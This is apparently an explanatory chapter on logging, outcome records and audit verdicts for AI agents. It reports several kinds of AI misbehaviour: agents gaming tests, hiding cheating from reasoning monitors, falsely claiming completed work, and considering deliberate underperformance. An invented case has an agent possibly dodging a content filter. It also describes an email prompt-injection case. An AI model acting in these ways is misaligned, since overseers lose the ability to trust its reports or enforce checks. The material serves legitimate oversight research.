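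The entries are good evidence that the system stopped for a person before it sent anything. They also show that the reviewer was the same person who started the run. If the company's policy required a second person to check group emails, entries 6 and 8 would be enough to show the violation.

The printed log ends while the agent is writing the second draft. It doesn't record whether the agent finished the draft, whether anyone approved it or whether it was sent. An auditor can't assume that the review rule applied again, because the settings specify only that approval comes after the email is generated, and the log shows one review. The most important rule for such an agent is that a person must approve the version recipients receive. To check that this happened, the auditor would need the later entries and a hash of each draft.

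Entry 7 contains a stated reason. The language model concluded that the email existed because the progress records included an event called "generated html email" at 08:24:37. No printed entry has that name. Entry 4 probably describes the same event in different words, but an auditor would have to confirm this in the progress records. The work item's identifier seems to contain two more times, 08:23:18 and 08:24:44 on the same day, and the second may be when the system created the request. If the entries had a time field and used the same event names as the progress records, an auditor would not have to infer the times or match the events.

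### Four measures of a log

Nian and colleagues propose two measures for recorded actions and two for the phases of a run. Action coverage is the share of policy-relevant actions that left any trace in the log. Let R be the set of all policy-relevant actions in the run, and C the set of those for which the auditor can recover at least one field. With vertical bars for the number of items in a set:

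Action coverage = |C| / |R|

Coverage alone rewards shallow logs, since an entry that says only "tool called" counts in full. Record fidelity therefore measures how much of each recorded action survives. For an action s, let N(s) be the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct its effect, and L(s) the set of fields recoverable from the log:

Record fidelity = (1 / |C|) × the sum, over every s in C, of |N(s) ∩ L(s)| / |N(s)|

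The symbol ∩ denotes the fields in both sets. The auditor calculates the recoverable share for each recorded action and then averages the shares.

For the other two measures, the auditor divides the run into segments. Each segment is a series of consecutive steps in the same phase, such as retrieval or approval. A segment counts as observed if the auditor can infer from the log that it took place and which phase it belonged to.

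Lifecycle phase coverage = observed segments / all segments

Gap burden = total length of the unobserved segments

The operator can measure length in steps or in time but has to use the same unit throughout. Gap burden is the only one of the four measures for which lower is better. It is useful because phase coverage treats all segments alike, regardless of length. Nian and colleagues note that a log with a phase coverage of 0.9 could be missing one step or a thousand.

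Consider an invented run of the customer-email agent with ten relevant actions in six phases:

| Phase | Relevant actions | Logged |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Two customer queries, one request to an outside service | 3 of 3 |
| First attempt | Send command | 0 of 1 |
| Block | Refusal by the policy filter | 0 of 1 |
| Revision | Read a template, save a new draft | 2 of 2 |
| Approval | Request to a manager, manager's reply | 2 of 2 |
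| Sending | Send command | 1 of 1 |

The log has eight of the ten actions, so action coverage is 0.8. It has four of the six phases, so phase coverage is 0.67. The two missing phases lasted one step each, so the gap burden is 2 steps.

Suppose each of the eight logged actions needs five fields: its type, time, arguments, result and caller. The log preserves the type, time and arguments for all eight actions, which makes 24 fields. It preserves the result for six actions and the caller for none. The auditor can therefore recover 30 of 40 fields, so record fidelity is 0.75. Dividing 30 by 40 works only because every action needs the same number of fields.

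The two missing results belong to the customer queries, so despite a fidelity of 0.75, the auditor can't establish which customer data the agent received, which was the point of the investigation. Fidelity can also rise when a log gets worse. If the harness lost one of the two query entries entirely, the log would contain seven actions with 27 of 35 fields recorded. Fidelity would increase to 0.77 while coverage fell to 0.7, so an operator should always report both.

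Nian and colleagues set thresholds for all four measures in their definition of an auditable run, but offer no guidance on how high they should be. A coverage of 0.8 might be enough for an agent that summarises news articles, but for a payment agent, the missing fifth could include a disputed payment.

### How a missing phase hides a blocked action

The surviving entries of this run show that the agent queried the records, prepared a draft, obtained a manager's approval and sent the email. They do not show that the filter had blocked the first version. Suppose company policy allows a manager to approve ordinary emails but requires the compliance officer to approve any email that the filter has previously blocked. Under that policy, the agent broke the rule, but someone who reads only these entries would conclude that it complied.

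Nian and colleagues use a similar case to explain why they count phases as well as actions. The log in their case also omits a blocked attempt and a retry, so the auditor can't tell a clean run from one in which the agent worked around a policy check. The invented run is worse because the auditor has no reason to suspect that anything is missing and would confidently reach the wrong verdict.

An auditor also needs to know what the agent changed between the blocked email and the final one. The agent may have removed a customer's account number, as the filter was meant to ensure, or it may have written the digits out as words so that the filter no longer recognised them. A careful reader could notice the spelled-out digits in the final email, but only the blocked version would show what the agent was responding to. The entry for a refused action should therefore include that action's full arguments.

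Phase coverage doesn't help anyone notice a gap in the record, because calculating it requires already knowing how many phases took place. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the measure alone can't distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded, and suggest that the software may have to mark the beginning and end of each phase. For example, if a policy filter normally writes "check started" and "check passed" for every email, missing entries would be suspicious. If it writes an entry only when it blocks an email, the lack of an entry could mean either that the email passed the check or that the entry was lost.

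### Decision journals

A decision journal records why the agent acted. Cheng and colleagues want it to cover each decision's outcome, reasoning and circumstances. They also expect an agent to explain a decision on request, including the data sources it consulted, the constraints it considered and how confident it was.

An auditor can check some of these statements against the rest of the log. If the agent claims to have consulted a price database, the log should contain a span for the query. If it claims that a manager ruled out a supplier, the goal record or a message should contain that instruction. Confidence is harder to verify because a single run contains nothing to compare a statement such as "90% sure" with.

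Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This text is most worth keeping when the same action could have had different causes. In the blocked email case, a line such as "the filter looks for digits, so use words" would be strong evidence of evasion. The reasoning can also include plans that the agent considered and rejected, which do not appear in the tool calls. If an agent sent a file to a stranger, its reasoning may mention a web page that contained an instruction to send it, which would help investigators discover an outside attack.

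*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor detect cheating. The model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model, acting as the monitor, caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the actions and 95% when it also saw the reasoning.

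They then trained the model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With too much of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Developers who train a model to write journals that look respectable may therefore destroy the evidence the journals are kept to provide.

### Evidence that stated reasoning leaves things out

Even without such pressure, reasoning can omit what determined an answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it reflects the factors that influenced the result. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer. One hint was a user's opinion, and another was a note suggesting that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

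When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the hint appeared in the model's reasoning. It appeared in 25% of cases on average for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. For the hint about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

In a further experiment, on behavior closer to misconduct, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

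The results of Baker and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues are compatible. Cheating on a programming task takes several steps, and a model that works them out in writing is likely to reveal the cheating, but a model can pick option C because of a hint without working anything out in writing. Written reasoning should therefore be better evidence about complicated plans than about simple preferences, such as a preference for one of two similar suppliers.

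These experiments used models that developers have since replaced. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a broader OpenAI study of monitorability, the extent to which someone can detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, by reading its reasoning. They found that most of the leading models they tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was generally more revealing. Reinforcement learning at the scale they examined did not materially reduce monitorability.

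Findings about one model's reasoning may not hold for later models. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is less monitorable. An operator who replaces an agent's model could therefore end up with weaker evidence even if the journal format stays the same. The log should name the exact model behind each piece of reasoning, so that an auditor can look up how monitorable that model was instead of relying on results for an older one.

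An auditor learns more from what the reasoning contains than from what it leaves out. If the reasoning states a plan to get around the filter and the tool calls carry it out, the two support each other. The auditor learns little if the reasoning doesn't mention the filter, because the models in the hint experiments usually didn't mention the hint they had followed.

### Raw reasoning, summaries and later explanations

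The "reasoning" in a log may be the model's own text, a summary of it, or an explanation requested afterwards. Each supports different conclusions, so the log should specify which one it contains.

| Text in the log | How it came about | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | The model wrote it before acting | What the model wrote on the way to the action, though not everything that influenced it |
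| Provider's summary | The provider condensed the raw reasoning, often with another model | What the summary preserved, with a further chance of omission or error |
| Later explanation | A model answered a question about a past action | How the model accounts for the action now, given the records it was shown |

Operators can't always obtain the raw text, because some providers return only a summary. An investigator who finds no mention of the filter in a summary can't tell whether the model never wrote about it or the summary dropped it. If the provider retains the raw text, the operator should store the request identifier so that an investigator can ask for that text.

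Cheng and colleagues say an accountable agent should explain its actions on request, but these explanations are the weakest evidence of its original reasons. The model that answers may be a newer version, and it usually works from the same log as the auditor. It can give a plausible account of an action without any access to what led to it. These explanations can still help the auditor find relevant records. If the agent says it emailed the consultant because the product manager had asked it to, the auditor can look for that instruction and should rely on it rather than on the agent's explanation.

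## Recording outcomes

An auditor can have a complete activity log and still not know whether the task succeeded. That takes an outcome record. Consider an agent whose task is to pay a supplier's invoice of €2,300 by 30 April. People could mean four different things by the outcome of its run:

- The end state is how the run stopped. It may have finished, failed with an error or run out of time, or someone may have aborted it.
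- The output is what the agent delivered, in this case a payment confirmation for the accounts team.
- The effect is what changed outside the agent, such as the money reaching the supplier's account.
- The judgement is somebody's conclusion about whether the run met its goal.

An agent's run can finish and deliver a payment confirmation even though the supplier received nothing. A run can also time out just after the bank accepts the payment, so a timeout does not necessarily mean that the payment failed. If the money arrives on 2 May, after the deadline, the supplier has been paid but the run has missed its goal.

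Agents also fail to report work they have completed. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examined embodied agents, which navigate a space and handle objects in it. InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 episodes. In 201 of them, it did not report completion and mostly kept navigating, so anyone who relied on its reports would have missed about half its successes. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success in only four episodes.

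### Fields of the outcome record

The table shows an invented record for the payment agent, written when the run ended on 27 April.

| Field | Example entry | Who or what can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| End state and reason | Finished at 14:06, no error | The harness |
| Deliverables | Payment confirmation, with its hash and where the agent filed it | The file store |
| Changed external records | Bank: order for €2,300 "accepted". Ledger: invoice changed from "open" to "paid" | The bank and the ledger |
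| Success criteria | "Supplier receives €2,300 by 30 April": not yet checked | The accounts clerk |
| Side effects | The agent also changed the supplier's stored phone number | A comparison of the data before and after |
| Open obligations | Clerk to confirm receipt on 30 April | The clerk's manager |
| Corrections and reversals | None so far | Whoever makes them |

The outcome record takes its criteria from the goal record and adds who checked them, when and how. "Not yet checked" is a valid entry, and more useful than a premature "yes". If the run ends early, the reason matters as much as the end state. Cheng and colleagues mention missing resources as one reason to abort a run, and an operator would respond to that differently than to a safety violation.

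The harness should record the end state itself. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested software that depended on progress markers written by the agent. The software stopped 22.7% of runs because a marker was missing, which left work unfinished. The paper concludes that such markers help with diagnosis but are unsafe to rely on alone when trusted software events show the same state.

A correction needs its own entry because it rarely undoes every effect of the original action. If a firm pays a supplier twice and the supplier returns the second payment, the bank will record three transactions, and the firm may have paid a fee. If a sender recalls an email, the recipient may already have read it.

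### Two payments with the same log

Suppose the agent processes two identical invoices in separate runs. Each time, it calls the payment tool with the correct account and amount, the payment service returns "success", and the agent reports that it has paid the invoice. The supplier receives the money in the first run, but in the second the payment service loses the order after accepting it.

The logs are identical except for times and reference numbers, because the difference arose in a system outside the harness. The agent's report adds nothing, since it only repeats the response the agent received. The auditor therefore has to ask the bank or the supplier.

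The agent could have queried the bank before reporting success, and the log would then contain the bank's answer. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested whether agents make such checks. They ran 519 tasks on copies of seven websites, once normally and once with an obstacle that a competent user could overcome. In one group of obstacles, the website returned an apparently successful response but left the data on its server unchanged.

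Six agents attempted 504 runs of this kind and failed 70% of them, ranging from 62% to 94% by model. The same agents failed more than 40% of all tasks on the unmodified sites, so the false response did not cause all these failures. In the wider group of tasks that required checking the result, human participants passed 85% on their first attempt, while the agents passed between 20% and 41%. This comparison is rough because the human participants tried only a sample of the tasks.

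The scoring method would also suit an outcome record. Yin and colleagues ignored what the agents claimed and checked how the server's data changed during each run against two lists, one of required changes and one of data the agent had to leave alone. In a task to mark five invoice emails as read, an agent that marked only four failed, as did one that marked all five and an unrelated message. An operator can write similar lists for a payment agent. However, the comparison covers only the systems on the lists, and on a live system it may also pick up other people's changes.

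A query immediately after the run can also be too early, because the bank may correctly report a payment as "accepted" and then reject it the next day. The example record therefore includes a check on 30 April.

### Reports of work that agents had not done

Agents also make claims that their own logs contradict. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. The files fitted within each model's context window, and the prompts did not pressure the agents to lie. The researchers used the transcripts to establish which files each agent had read, and counted a file as read if the transcript contained even one line found in no other file.

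The agent did not reach every file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that reached every file. A language model classified the wording of the reports, so some classifications may be wrong, but the file counts came directly from the transcripts.

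When its review was incomplete, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed to have completed it in 59% of cases and never omitted the gap without making a false claim. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in about 10% of such cases but failed to mention the gap in 66%. An auditor who looks only for false statements would miss most of Grok-4.6's misleading reports.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents wrote in real programming sessions against the agents' records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

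Much of the evidence behind such claims was genuine but concerned the wrong thing. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to a different repository from the one the user had asked about, and reported "Done". Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the health check result came from the older version, which was still running. An outcome record would expose both errors if it gave the destination and exact version of each deliverable.

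Yang and colleagues also measured the follow-up when a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. It took an average of 4.3 further user messages and a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. They could not measure the effects of claims that nobody challenged.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with databases in simulated customer service. One airline agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database contained no refund. Such false claims of success made up 45% of failed runs in the airline tasks and 48% in retail. The share was 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani treats the effect of independent checking as a hypothesis, because only one domain allowed it and that domain produced just 15 false successes.

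In the same study, two of the four agent designs tested in AppWorld, a test with simulated personal apps, always wrote "success" in the status field when they finished, whatever had happened. An auditor should check whether a status field can ever contain "fail" before relying on it.

Operators may want another language model to check the reports. Advani tested five models as judges and measured how often each rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. No judge scored above 0.65, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, largely because confident closing messages misled them. In Yang and colleagues' study, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better with instructions based on common types of false claim. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

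Both the tasks and the models differed. Yang and colleagues' checker compared claims with evidence already in the transcript. This method can reveal that an agent never opened a file, but no checker could use it to find the lost payment, because the evidence is at the bank.

### Results that arrive after the run

Some outcomes take weeks or months to appear. A lending agent may approve a loan that meets every criterion, and the borrower may stop paying 14 months later. Code written by an agent may pass all its tests and fail weeks later, when the firm first uses it to close the quarterly accounts.

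The bank should store the run's identifier with the loan so that staff who learn of the default can find the run. A software team should store the identifier with the commit, the saved set of code changes, so that the team can trace a faulty line of code to the run.

Staff should record the later result as a new, dated entry and leave the original in place, as with an amendment to the goal record. They should also record the result separately from any view of its cause. The borrower may have lost a job, or another team may have changed software that the agent's code relied on. An auditor assesses the approval on the information available on 3 March, so the default alone does not show that the agent broke a rule.

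If nobody has reported a fault, the code may work or nobody may have used it yet. Similarly, a borrower who has not defaulted may still do so, so "no default as of 1 September" is a better entry than "successful". The bank also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so an agent that turns away many reliable borrowers can still have an excellent repayment record.

An auditor can do little with a late result if the operator has already deleted the log. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation requires it. They cite Anthropic's practice at the time of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected policy violation. If a loan defaults in its second year, the log of the decision to grant it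 would already be gone, because nobody would have had a reason to request an extension. They also suggest longer storage from the start for riskier uses, including financial decisions, which suits loans better.

### Retiring an agent

When a firm retires its payment agent, some payments may still be in transit and some invoices in dispute. The completion and termination states in Cheng and colleagues' framework apply to a single run, so the operator needs a separate record for the end of the deployed agent. It should contain:

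- who retired the agent, when and why, and who or what took over its work;
- the final configuration and memory contents, and whether the operator archived or deleted them;
- every account, access key, grant and scheduled task, with confirmation from the relevant system that it no longer works;
- every open obligation, with its new owner and a date;
- where the logs are, who is responsible for them and when that person may delete them.

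The confirmations should come from the systems themselves. A forgotten access key would let other software act under the retired agent's name, and an auditor might attribute those actions to the agent. The record also needs a contact who can add late results. If a supplier complains in September about a payment by an agent that the firm retired in June, the contact has to be able to add the complaint to the record of the original run.

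### The objection that only outcomes matter

Examining how the agent worked may seem pointless if the supplier received the money and the borrower repaid the loan. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) discusses this objection as it applies to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare agents. Supporters of the objection argue that "a win is a win", because an agent that succeeds by an unexpected shortcut has still shown a capability, and evaluators can test separately for costly or dangerous behaviour.

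Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success predicts little if it depended on something that exists only in the test. Dangerous steps on the way to a correct result also matter for deployment, and some leave no trace in the result. For example, OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately underperforming in one test before it answered honestly.

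They collected cases in which the logs showed problems that were not visible in the scores. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether a fuller check of outcomes would also have found them.

| What the score showed | What the log showed | Would a fuller outcome check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to research questions | Agents had found the test's answers online and copied them | No, the answers were correct |
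| Repaired software bugs | Agents had looked up later versions of the code in the project's history | No, the repairs worked |
| A reproduced scientific figure | The agent had read text files instead of running the required scripts | Probably not |
| Completed web tasks | Nearly 40% of the successes involved policy violations | Only if the violation changed some data |
| Good average performance | Some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount | Yes, by comparing the amounts |

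The first three cases support the argument well. The wrong refunds support it less, because they are effects on the world that a crude score did not measure, and a good outcome record would show them without any analysis of the agent's steps.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, across 13 agents. Some rise was inevitable, because the search for errors began with tasks that almost every agent failed. But Amazon researchers who reviewed the tasks separately agreed with their assessment on 41 of the 50.

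The flawed answer keys show that a check against a database is reliable only if the expected result is correct. Advani's airline data came from a successor to this test. If some of the errors carried over, some of the "false successes" may have been correct actions marked as failures.

On 13 of the sound tasks, simulated customers pressed the agent to break policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, for example by granting an improper refund. An airline choosing between them by score alone would have missed this difference.

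The outcome matters most to a supplier waiting to be paid. But the agent might have paid that supplier on time by using another employee's credentials. The outcome record would show a success, and an auditor would find the violation only by checking the log and the permissions.

### What an incident investigation adds

When a run causes harm, investigators also have to explain why. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace accidents through a chain of causes. They distinguish three kinds of cause. The table illustrates them with invented explanations for the lost payment.

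| Cause | What it covers | Possible explanation for the lost payment |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, the software around the model | The harness treated "accepted" as "paid" |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The payment service was faulty and returned a false success message |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent overlooked a warning that the payment was pending |

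"Cognitive" here describes observable flaws in behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. Several causes can combine in one incident, and each may need a different remedy. The firm could correct its harness, demand repairs from the payment service or make the agent check the bank statement.

Investigators need more than a description of the harm to choose between explanations of an incident. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the surrounding software, along with a change log for each model version. They also ask for records of any tool errors, how the agent gained access to the tool, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Because much of this is sensitive, the incident report can contain exact version numbers and redacted logs, and investigators can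 request the rest. They may also need access to the same model version to re-run the incident.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, allowed an attacker to make the assistant reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without any action by the user. Using public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify a contextual cause, the malicious email, and a system cause, the failure of Copilot's software to filter it. They could not tell whether the model mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would have needed the activity logs and the model's reasoning, and even the reasoning might have left out the cause.

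The framework also covers hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm. If the bank blocks the agent's payment to a fraudster, no money moves and the outcome record lists no loss. An operator who investigates only harmful outcomes would never ask why the agent tried to pay. The outcome record should therefore flag blocked and reversed actions for review, even when nothing changed in the end.

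## How records support an audit verdict

An auditor uses the records of a run to reach a verdict. Nian and colleagues say that a verdict an organisation can defend has five parts, written V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The table applies these parts to an invented version of the email case.

| Part | Auditor's question | Example finding | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, the action | What did the agent do? | It emailed a customer's account details to an outside address | Log entry with the full arguments |
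| c, the context | What led up to the action? | A filter had blocked an earlier draft, and a manager approved the second | Entries for blocks, retries and approvals |
| ν, compliance | Did the action follow the policy? | No, the compliance officer had to approve it | The policy in force and every field it refers to |
| r, responsibility | Who or what was responsible? | An administrator had named the wrong approver in the settings | Records of delegation, approval and configuration |
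| σ, integrity | Can others trust the evidence? | Yes, an outsider can verify the log's signatures | Protection that began when the software wrote the entries |

The argument from documentation to auditability has three premises:

1. An auditor can hold someone accountable for an agent's action only after establishing all five parts.
2. Each part needs evidence that the others do not provide.
3. Nobody can produce that evidence after the run.

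If all three are true, an organisation that wants to answer for its agents has to record this evidence while they work.

### Evidence that nobody can add later

If the harness never recorded who approved an email, and no other trace of the approval survives, an auditor cannot identify the approver later. Similarly, signing a log lets an operator show that nobody changed it after it was signed, but not that nobody changed it before.

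Some evidence survives without a log. Nian and colleagues tested a method that uses a secret key to slightly alter a model's word choices as it writes, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the correct agent. In a test with every agent identifier removed, its agent-level attribution accuracy was only about 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives.

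The method is not really an exception, because the operator has to embed the signal during the run. It also shows only who wrote the text, not whether anyone approved it. The evidence has to exist before the audit, but the operator need not have recorded it. For example, the recipient may have a copy of the email.

### Whether a verdict needs all five parts

Nian and colleagues argue that all five parts are necessary because any one can be missing while the others are present. A log may contain every action but no approvals, so the auditor cannot judge compliance. It may show a clear violation by a sub-agent but not who assigned the task. A log with all this information may still be stored in a database that any administrator can edit.

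They also considered whether a sixth part was missing. They argue that timeliness belongs under compliance, where they measure the delay between a violation and when the record reveals it. Privacy limits how an operator may collect and keep evidence, but it adds nothing to the verdict. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the list is complete.

This argument shows that none of the parts duplicates another. A verdict needs all five parts because of how Nian and colleagues define a verdict, and an auditor can reach narrower findings with fewer. For example, if a policy bans all email to a competitor, one trustworthy entry for such an email establishes a violation, whatever led up to it. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which shares several authors with *Auditable Agents*, Zhao and colleagues find violations but explicitly leave responsibility open. A firm investigating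 its own agent may also accept an unprotected log if nobody had a reason to alter it, although a regulator might not.

None of the five parts is specifically for recording what an action caused, so in a dispute about effects, such as the lost payment, the auditor also needs the outcome record.

Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole process. Nian and colleagues tested separate mechanisms but did not produce a five-part verdict on a deployed system.

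### Objections to the argument

Nian and colleagues answer four objections, including the claim that observability tools already provide what an auditor needs. They reply that these tools often leave out evidence such as approvals. This is a fair criticism of the tools they reviewed, but not of tracing in general, because an operator could add the missing fields to a tracing tool.

Nian and colleagues agree that blocking harmful actions matters, but point out that people will still ask why a filter blocked one action and allowed another, or who overrode it. They are answering the objection that blocking harmful actions matters more than explaining them afterwards. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had selected, but it also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), which someone has to be able to tell apart from real attacks.

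Nian and colleagues argue that audits will remain important even if models become better aligned and act more reliably as people intend, because many failures come from the surrounding system, including faulty tools, updated skills and careless approvals. For example, a well-behaved agent may email the wrong person because the address book is out of date, and the company would still have to find that out. Better alignment could nevertheless reduce the number of incidents, which would make detailed logs less useful for low-risk tasks.

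The last objection is that audit records cost too much and invade people's privacy. Nian and colleagues recommend recording only what the policies require, and redacting, encrypting or hashing sensitive content. This is the least complete of the four replies, because they measured the delay that Aegis causes but not storage or staff time, and they acknowledge they have not established which privacy protections leave enough detail for an audit.

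### How a missing field makes a rule undecidable

The principle behind the research agent's identical logs, which led to different verdicts, is Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents*. It covers structural policies, which are rules that software can check against recorded fields. It uses these symbols:

- π is the policy, and F(π) is the set of fields needed to check it.
- S(π) is the set of steps in the run whose entries could help to decide it, including approvals.
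- R(s, L) is the set of fields about step s that an auditor can recover from the log L.
- ⊥ means undecidable.

Provided S(π) contains at least one step, the proposition is:

If some field f in F(π) is missing from R(s, L) for every step s in S(π), then π(L) = ⊥.

Suppose a manager has to approve every external email before the agent sends it. To check this, an auditor needs the recipient, the time of sending, the time of approval and the approver's role. If the harness records that "a user" approved each email but omits the user's role, the auditor cannot tell whether a manager approved any of them, however many entries there are.

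The proof is short because Nian and colleagues define a policy as decidable only if every required field appears somewhere among the relevant steps. They call the proposition "not a deep result", but it is useful to operators, who can check each rule against the log's format before the first run, while they can still add any missing field.

An auditor can reach a verdict on an action only if the log records every required field for that action. If the log gives the approver's role for one email but not for another, the auditor cannot judge the second email, even though every required field appears somewhere in the log.

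An auditor can sometimes reach a verdict even when records are missing. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents a method for checking privacy rules against incomplete logs, in which each condition is true, false or unknown. If a rule requires both A and B, and A is false, the rule is broken even if B is unknown.

Suppose an email needs prior approval and an encrypted attachment. If a complete approval log shows that nobody approved the email, then the email broke the rule, and the auditor does not need to know about the encryption. Proposition 1 gives the wrong answer here if the encryption field counts as required. The proposition is sound only if "required" means that the auditor could not reach a verdict from the rest of the log alone.

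### The structural policy decidability rate

Nian and colleagues measure how many rules a log can settle. If Π is the set of policies that apply to a run, and vertical bars again give the number of items in a set:

Structural policy decidability rate = |{π in Π : π(L) ≠ ⊥}| / |Π|

The following invented example has five rules for the email agent:

| Rule | What the log contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
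| A manager approves external emails in advance | Approval without the approver's role | Undecidable |
| The agent sends no email after 18:00 | All sending times, the latest at 14:02 | Compliance |
| The agent writes only to addresses on the customer list | An address that is not on the list | Violation |
| The agent removes customer data before it calls an outside service | No data categories | Undecidable |
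| The agent uses the approved model version | The approved version number in every model call | Compliance |

An auditor can use the log to decide whether the agent followed three of the five rules, so the rate is 0.6. The violation counts as one of the three because the rate measures the quality of the record, not the agent's conduct. If the operator added the approver's role to the log, the auditor could decide a fourth rule and the rate would rise to 0.8.

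The operator could also reach 0.8 by adding five trivial rules decidable from the existing log, which would bring the total to eight decidable rules out of ten, but the auditor would learn nothing more about the approvals. Reporting the undecidable rules by name would prevent this.

### Rules that software cannot settle

Some important rules do not refer to any field. Nian and colleagues give the example that an agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer, and they leave such rules as an open problem.

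Garg and colleagues distinguish between objective conditions, which software can check using logs, and subjective ones, which need human input. For example, logs can show whether a hospital sent a message to a certain doctor, but deciding whether a message in ordinary language contains a patient's medical history requires understanding the text.

A sender can make this easier by tagging each message with the people and types of data it concerns. Software can then check the tags, but Garg and colleagues point out that the tags may not match the contents. An agent that wrongly tags a message "no personal data" would pass the check.

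Even the full text of a message may not be enough to determine whether it identifies someone, because that depends partly on what the recipient already knows, which the log does not record. An email about "the only dairy farmer on the island" contains no name or account number, but a local reader would know whom it describes.

An operator can write narrower structural rules, such as a ban on sending account numbers or any name from the customer table. These rules are worth checking, but an agent could follow all of them and still identify the farmer.

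In Garg and colleagues' method, software therefore settles every condition it can from the log and returns a "residual policy" containing only the open conditions, which a person can decide or software can check later against a fuller log. They analyzed the 84 clauses on sending information in the privacy rule of HIPAA, a US health law, and estimated that software could settle every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. A language model could now assess many of the remaining conditions, but an auditor would have to verify those assessments too.

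### Turning a general statement into an auditable claim

Organisations also make claims about everything an agent does, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. They adapted these conditions from ISAE 3000, an international standard under which accountants check that suitable criteria and sufficient evidence exist before they accept an engagement.

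The statement about external emails has none of the four elements. In their teaching example, which concerns a firm's document agent, Zhao and colleagues rewrite it as follows:

| Element | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: each external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved before sending |
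| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent log, written by the agent; grant log, written by the authorization server; delivery log, written by the mail gateway that all external email passes through |
| Decision rule | The claim is contradicted, supported or undecidable, as defined below |

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents. A customer who read the original might expect someone to look at each message, so the firm should publish the rewritten claim, not just use it internally.

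The three verdicts have exact definitions:

- **Contradicted** means that the required records establish a violation by an authenticated action within the claim's scope. "Authenticated" means that the auditor has confirmed that the agent really took the action. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
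- **Supported** means that the evidence shows the records captured every action in scope, and that each action complied.
- **Undecidable** covers all other cases. The auditor has to name the missing record.

### The document agent in five evidence states

Zhao and colleagues apply these definitions to five states of evidence. They constructed the records for teaching and did not run an agent.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
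|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration | March claim undecidable |
| B | Three logs agree about one email | This email complied |
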